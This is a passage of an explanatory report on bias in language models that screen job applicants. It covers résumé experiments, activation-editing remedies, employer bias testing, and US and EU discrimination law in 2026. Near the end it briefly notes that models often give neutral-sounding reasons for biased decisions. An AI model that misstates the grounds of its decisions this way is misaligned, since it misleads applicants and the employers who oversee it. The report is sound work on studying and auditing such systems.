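Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in a more realistic prompt. They took real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long warning against favouring any group. When the prompt had little other context, the racial gap in interview recommendations was 2 percentage points or less in four open models.

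The researchers then added Meta's name, the job's locations and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. Gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Women also gained an advantage, though usually a smaller one.

Asking these three models for brief reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The diversity language on Meta's website didn't explain the preference, which remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted that language.

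The extra context also made the models stricter, which could have exposed an existing preference. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one. If scores follow a bell curve, a 2-point gap at 87% would grow to only about 3.6 points at 40%, so strictness explains little of the rise to 11 points. The results are strong evidence that employers need to test an instruction in the full prompt they will use, including the company description.

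### Using several models or repeated runs

Running the same model several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation but not consistent bias. If an applicant's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging four independent runs reduces that to 0.5. A 0.3-point penalty for mentioning a mosque stays at 0.3, and the employer pays for four runs.

Using different models may help if their biases differ. Xu and colleagues tried this against models' preference for their own writing. They added two small Llama models to the main one and let the majority decide. They also separately tested an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The table shows how much more often each model, or the panel it led, chose the model's own summary than the human one, in percentage points after adjusting for quality:

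| Main model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but the small models may have added little more than noise. If two voters choose at random, they outvote the main model a quarter of the time, which halves its preference. That alone would reduce GPT-4o's figure from 82 to 41. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the panel was still good at choosing the better summary, which an employer would need to know before replacing one capable model with a panel of weaker ones.

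### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks tried to make race harder for a model to use, rather than telling the model to ignore it. They used the method from their university experiment, which moves the model's activations (its internal representation of the text) to the midpoint of a direction representing race. They first adjusted this direction for how much each number in the activations normally varies. They did the same for gender.

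As the model reads a résumé, the method changes each activation v as follows:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose texts about one group average 4 on this measure and texts about the other average 2, so b is 3. Résumés that measure 3.8 and 2.1 would both move to 3. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers apply the change at every layer of the model and to every piece of text.

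In the realistic prompts, the edit reduced racial and gender gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than 1. The next table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The acceptance rates come from the realistic setting.

| Model | Change in MMLU accuracy | Applicants accepted before the edit | Applicants accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
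| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 points | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 points | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 points | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 points | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't be the main reason Gemma 3 12B accepted more applicants after the edit, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. If one group's acceptance rate were 12 points above the other's, raising the lower rate to match would increase the average by 6 points. The average rose by 13.5, so the edit also made the model more lenient in general. MMLU doesn't measure whether the edited models could still identify the best applicants, which matters more to an employer than general knowledge.

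No one appears to have directly replicated this hiring experiment yet, and related work gives mixed support. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, in which a similar method removed about half of the racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt changed. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* altered activations to reduce dialect bias and found no measurable loss on MMLU or a mathematics test, but its samples were too small to detect a loss of one or two points.

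Removing a single direction may also leave information that the model stores in more complicated ways. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method meant to remove that information too, and tests it on biographies from 28 professions, among other texts. A setting controls how strongly the method removes gender, and the researchers vary it to measure how much useful information is lost.

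*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that several methods for reducing one bias can worsen another. An employer that edits race and gender out of a model should therefore also test for bias by age, disability and religion. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black applicants with White applicants and men with women. This editing also requires access to the model's internals, so employers who use a closed model would depend on its developer to do it.

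### Testing and correcting the scores

An employer can run its own counterfactual test on past answers to its own questions, with the exact model, rubric and company description it will use. By the formula given earlier, the test needs (2.80 / 0.1)² = 784 independent pairs to reliably detect an average penalty of 0.1 points, if paired score differences have a standard deviation of 1 point. Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the whole configured system, so a new model, prompt or rubric calls for a new test.

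The test should also check that the model still recognises good answers. Castleman and colleagues' method can test both bias and accuracy, using pairs of résumés generated from an employer's own job descriptions. A person should check the pairs. The researchers checked 80 of theirs and removed four with minor errors. They caution that passing such a test is necessary but doesn't prove that the model will choose well among real applicants.

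Yashwant and colleagues designed their test so that employers can repeat it cheaply whenever a system changes. Their report compares each result with a strict research threshold and a more relaxed one for executives and lawyers. An employer should decide which threshold counts before it sees the results, or it may choose the one it passes. It should also monitor real outcomes separately for each position, because the pymetrics data showed that pooling positions can hide a gap.

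If a test finds a consistent error, the employer may be able to correct it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends estimating such errors from a small sample of human-marked answers and adjusting the scores. Very small samples are often enough for surface features such as grammar, but judgements about content usually need much larger ones. This adjustment works when a model is too harsh on everyone. When scores differ between language groups, researchers must first establish whether the gap reflects bias or a real difference in proficiency, as Gayed points out. Adding points to one group's scores would also make the result depend directly on an applicant's background.

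An employer can also check the scores against later job performance, and interview a random sample of applicants below the cut-off to see how many were suitable. If the model rejects 1,000 applicants and 10 of 50 interviewed at random turn out to be suitable, it has probably missed about 200 suitable people, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 330. Comparing these misses across groups would take a larger sample.

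### Appeal to a person

An applicant who thinks a score is wrong could ask a recruiter to review it. If 5% of 10,000 applicants appealed and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 83 hours. A large employer could manage that, but the reviews would help only if the recruiter judged each answer independently.

Human recruiters are also biased, including about culture. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the sociologist Lauren Rivera's finding that recruiters at elite firms favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities and style of presenting themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites evidence from recruitment platforms that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer messages from recruiters than other citizens.

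The person reviewing an appeal should use the same evidence-based rubric as the model and read a redacted copy of the answer. They should also record a judgement before seeing the model's score, because people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment largely followed biased recommendations. Even a well-designed appeal process helps only applicants who know that a model scored them and have reason to suspect a mistake.

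## What the law requires of hiring tools

Dialect, phrasing and where someone volunteers are not themselves protected characteristics, so it is harder for an applicant to bring a legal challenge when a tool marks her down for them. The penalty can still be unlawful in both the United States and Europe. She can claim disparate treatment because of her ethnicity or religion, or disparate impact on her group.

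### A disparate-impact claim, step by step

The main US federal statute on hiring discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court first applied it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required applicants to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than White ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without such intent.

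Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

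Suppose a language model scores written answers for a warehouse job and marks down African American English. At the first step, a counterfactual test could show that the dialect lowers scores, but showing how many Black applicants lose interviews as a result requires selection rates from the employer's records. Selection rates alone would not show that dialect caused the gap, so an applicant with both kinds of evidence has a much stronger case than an applicant with only one. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, the statute lets a court treat the whole process as one practice, which may help applicants challenge a model whose workings are obscure.

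At the second step, the employer might show that the scores correlate with supervisors' ratings. That would support the score as a whole, but the score could still include a penalty unrelated to warehouse work. At the third step, the applicant could propose one of the remedies already described, such as a rubric that credits specific facts. She would need evidence that it picks good workers equally well, but most experiments on remedies measured only how much they reduced bias.

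Title VII protects majority groups on the same terms as minority groups, as the Supreme Court confirmed for disparate treatment in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Many recent models slightly favour women and Black applicants. A White man could therefore sue over such a preference, although most of the measured gaps are too small to fail the four-fifths rule.

The 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust test scores, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer can't close a gap by adding points to one group's scores. Discarding the results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results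 would have made it liable. The Court still allowed employers to consider how to make a test fair to everyone while designing it. Correcting a rubric before scoring any applicants is therefore much safer than changing scores afterwards.

Federal guidelines from 1980 give language some extra protection by defining national-origin discrimination to include denying someone an opportunity because they have the cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national-origin group. That comes close to describing a penalty for a cultural marker. But the EEOC, which issued the guidelines, plans to rescind them, according to Today's General Counsel's *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*.

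### Federal enforcement in 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII against employers. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to move away from disparate impact, and Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, describes a reported directive for the EEOC to close all disparate-impact complaints by September of that year. In June 2026 the agency adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes disparate treatment, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

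On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional and proposing a much narrower reading of Title VII. The table compares Title VII with the office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

| Step | Title VII | The Office's reading |
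|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the impact | The same, with facts showing the cause required from the first complaint |
| Justification | The employer shows job-relatedness and business necessity | The practice need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and common tests count as job-related unless shown otherwise |
| Alternative | A second way to win if the employer justifies the practice | Required before any employer is liable, and the alternative must work equally well, with cost taken into account |

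The last row may matter most. Under the statute, if the employer can't justify its practice, the applicant wins at the second step without having to produce an alternative. Under the Office's reading, she must always produce one, and she loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so a broad disparate impact rule pushes employers to adjust their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It uses *Ricci* as its main example. It argues that disparate impact should be used only to expose practices that are probably disguised intentional discrimination. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

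*EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, summarises a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC leaders published on 1 July. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording about effects. They add that the Office relies on an opinion in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed, and that *Callais* concerned electoral districts. They argue that disparate impact is one of the few legal reasons for employers to check automated systems.

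The rebuttal seems stronger on the statute's text, since Congress in 1991 set out a separate burden for the employer. The Office's worry about incentives is real, but *Ricci* shows that courts can punish employers who respond to a gap by discriminating.

When a language model scores applicants, the outcome under the narrower reading would depend on how a court defined the practice. If the court defined it as scoring written answers, the employer would probably win, because that is plausibly related to almost any office job. Deducting a point for African American English, however, would be hard to defend for a job that involves no writing. An applicant would therefore need evidence that isolates the penalty, which a counterfactual test provides.

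The opinion does not bind courts or amend Title VII. Husch Blackwell notes that private applicants can still sue and states can enforce their own laws. The Office also did not extend the opinion to age discrimination, because a separate statute governs it and the Constitution treats age differently from race.

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Before the vote, the law firm Ogletree reported that the agency's published agenda projected an effective date in January 2027. Disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII, because only Congress or the courts can remove it. The guidelines had told employers how to validate a test that produced unequal results. The Office of Legal Counsel objected to their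 detail, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that compares scores with job performance.

The EEOC also voted that day to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). Those reports covered employees but not rejected applicants, so they were not direct evidence about hiring tools. But without them, regulators have less information for deciding which employers to examine.

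Law firms now give employers conflicting advice. Jackson Lewis suggests keeping validation records but says employers may reasonably reduce the scope of their validation work, while Husch Blackwell recommends continuing as before. Continuing looks safer for a company that uses a language model, because a private lawsuit may reach court years later under a different administration. The Supreme Court may also change the rules before then. It has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, which could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

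### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading US case on automated screening, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

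Workday was not the employer, so the first dispute was whether anyone could sue it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers if they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls the decision a landmark. The decision matters for language models because a few suppliers may score applicants for thousands of employers.

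In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over proceed together on the claim that the tools have a disparate impact by age. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that she did so even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies, which may have used the software differently. These differences could become a problem at trial because, as with pymetrics, an average across all employers might hide large gaps at some of them or make a problem at a few look general.

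The number of people involved is uncertain. Sellers reports from court filings that employers used Workday's software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and suggests that the group could include hundreds of millions of applicants. But that figure counts applications, and if everyone had applied as often as Mobley, they would have come from about 11 million people, many of them under 40.

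The ruling of 22 June 2026 settled several narrower points, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe in detail:

- Applicants can sue under California's anti-discrimination law even if they live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.
- One applicant can proceed with a claim that the tools use proxies for disability, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.
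- The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

The disability claim is the part of the case most relevant to cultural markers. The applicant alleges that software can infer an unstated characteristic from harmless-looking details and reject people because of it. If software can infer cancer treatment from a gap in employment, it could also infer religion from the mention of a mosque. The ruling gives this argument only limited support. According to Maatman and colleagues, the judge rejected Workday's objection that the new allegations went beyond what she had permitted. She did not decide whether the software uses such details as proxies.

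According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge also refused in July 2026 to let Workday immediately appeal whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. A higher court could still reverse that decision.

By the summer of 2026 no court had found that Workday's tools discriminate. The courts had assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and considered whether the law would then allow a claim. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the tools caused unequal results, and Workday had yet to present its full defence. The case covers screening software in general, so even a final judgment may include little about how a language model scores a written answer.

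In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, job seekers argue that the scores Eightfold produces about applicants are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for governing credit checks. If a court agreed, applicants would have rights to know about such a report and to dispute errors in it. The claim does not allege discrimination, so they would not need to show that any group did worse. Few applicants ever learn their score, so a successful claim could also help people find evidence for a discrimination case.

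### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools before using them. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can remain in use despite a poor result.

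This calculation and a counterfactual test can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 100 Asian and 100 White applicants apply, and 50 from each group would pass a fair scorer. Ten of the Asian applicants mention a temple or gurdwara, and a penalty for the mention fails five who would otherwise pass. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, which looks acceptable, but a counterfactual test on those ten answers would reveal the penalty. If there is instead no penalty, but only 35 Asian applicants pass because fewer hold a licence that the job requires, the ratio falls to 0.70 and the counterfactual test would show no penalty.

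For tools that only give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. This can understate the gap at a strict cut-off. In the earlier example of two groups with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, selecting the top tenth of the higher-scoring group gave a ratio of 0.69. If the groups are equally large, about 54% of one and 46% of the other score above the overall median, so the ratio is 0.85.

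The audit also leaves out religion, age and disability. A penalty for volunteering at a mosque would affect the audit's result only if it changed the figures for race or sex.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's rules are the most useful to an applicant who wants to challenge the use of a proxy, which they define as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. The rules took effect in October 2025 and apply the state's anti-discrimination law to automated decisions. Employers must keep data from their automated decision systems for four years. Evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant in court. This gives California employers a reason to run counterfactual tests at a time when federal agencies are giving them fewer reasons to do so.

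Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. The statute also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring. It does not mention dialects or hobbies, so an applicant marked down for either would have to rely on the general ban on discriminatory effects.

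Colorado's broader 2024 law on high-risk AI required developers and employers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required employers to assess the impact of their systems. In 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

Several European Union directives ban indirect discrimination based on race and ethnic origin, religion, disability, age, sexual orientation and sex. Under the directive on race, a neutral practice is unlawful if it would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A bank could probably justify scoring applicants on how clearly they write German if the job involves writing to German customers, but it would struggle to justify lower scores for dialect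 if the job involves no writing.

The applicant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. The directive doesn't limit those facts to hiring statistics, so a counterfactual test could count as evidence, but it is harder to get access to the tool to run one. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a software developer of Russian origin without an interview, and she asked whom it had hired instead. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could take the company's refusal to provide it into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

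The reasoning in *CHEZ* (2015) might also protect an applicant whom a model wrongly takes for a member of an ethnic group. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, and a shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained. The Court of Justice held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The court described ethnicity as involving shared language, religion and cultural background, which cultural markers reveal.

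British law has a similar ban, and a Supreme Court decision makes it easier to apply to scores that nobody can explain. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion test that older and ethnic-minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that they didn't need to explain the gap. Applicants could therefore challenge a language model's scores without finding the word or phrase responsible, though the employer could still try to justify using them.

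The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign trained people to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell applicants about its use. A rejected applicant can also ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Employers should not rely on the scoring model alone for that explanation, since models often generate neutral reasons for biased decisions.

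The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on recruitment tools. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The ban on indirect discrimination applies regardless of when these duties start. Meeting them would not prove that a tool is lawful, because the Act sets no maximum gap in scores between groups and prescribes no particular test for bias.
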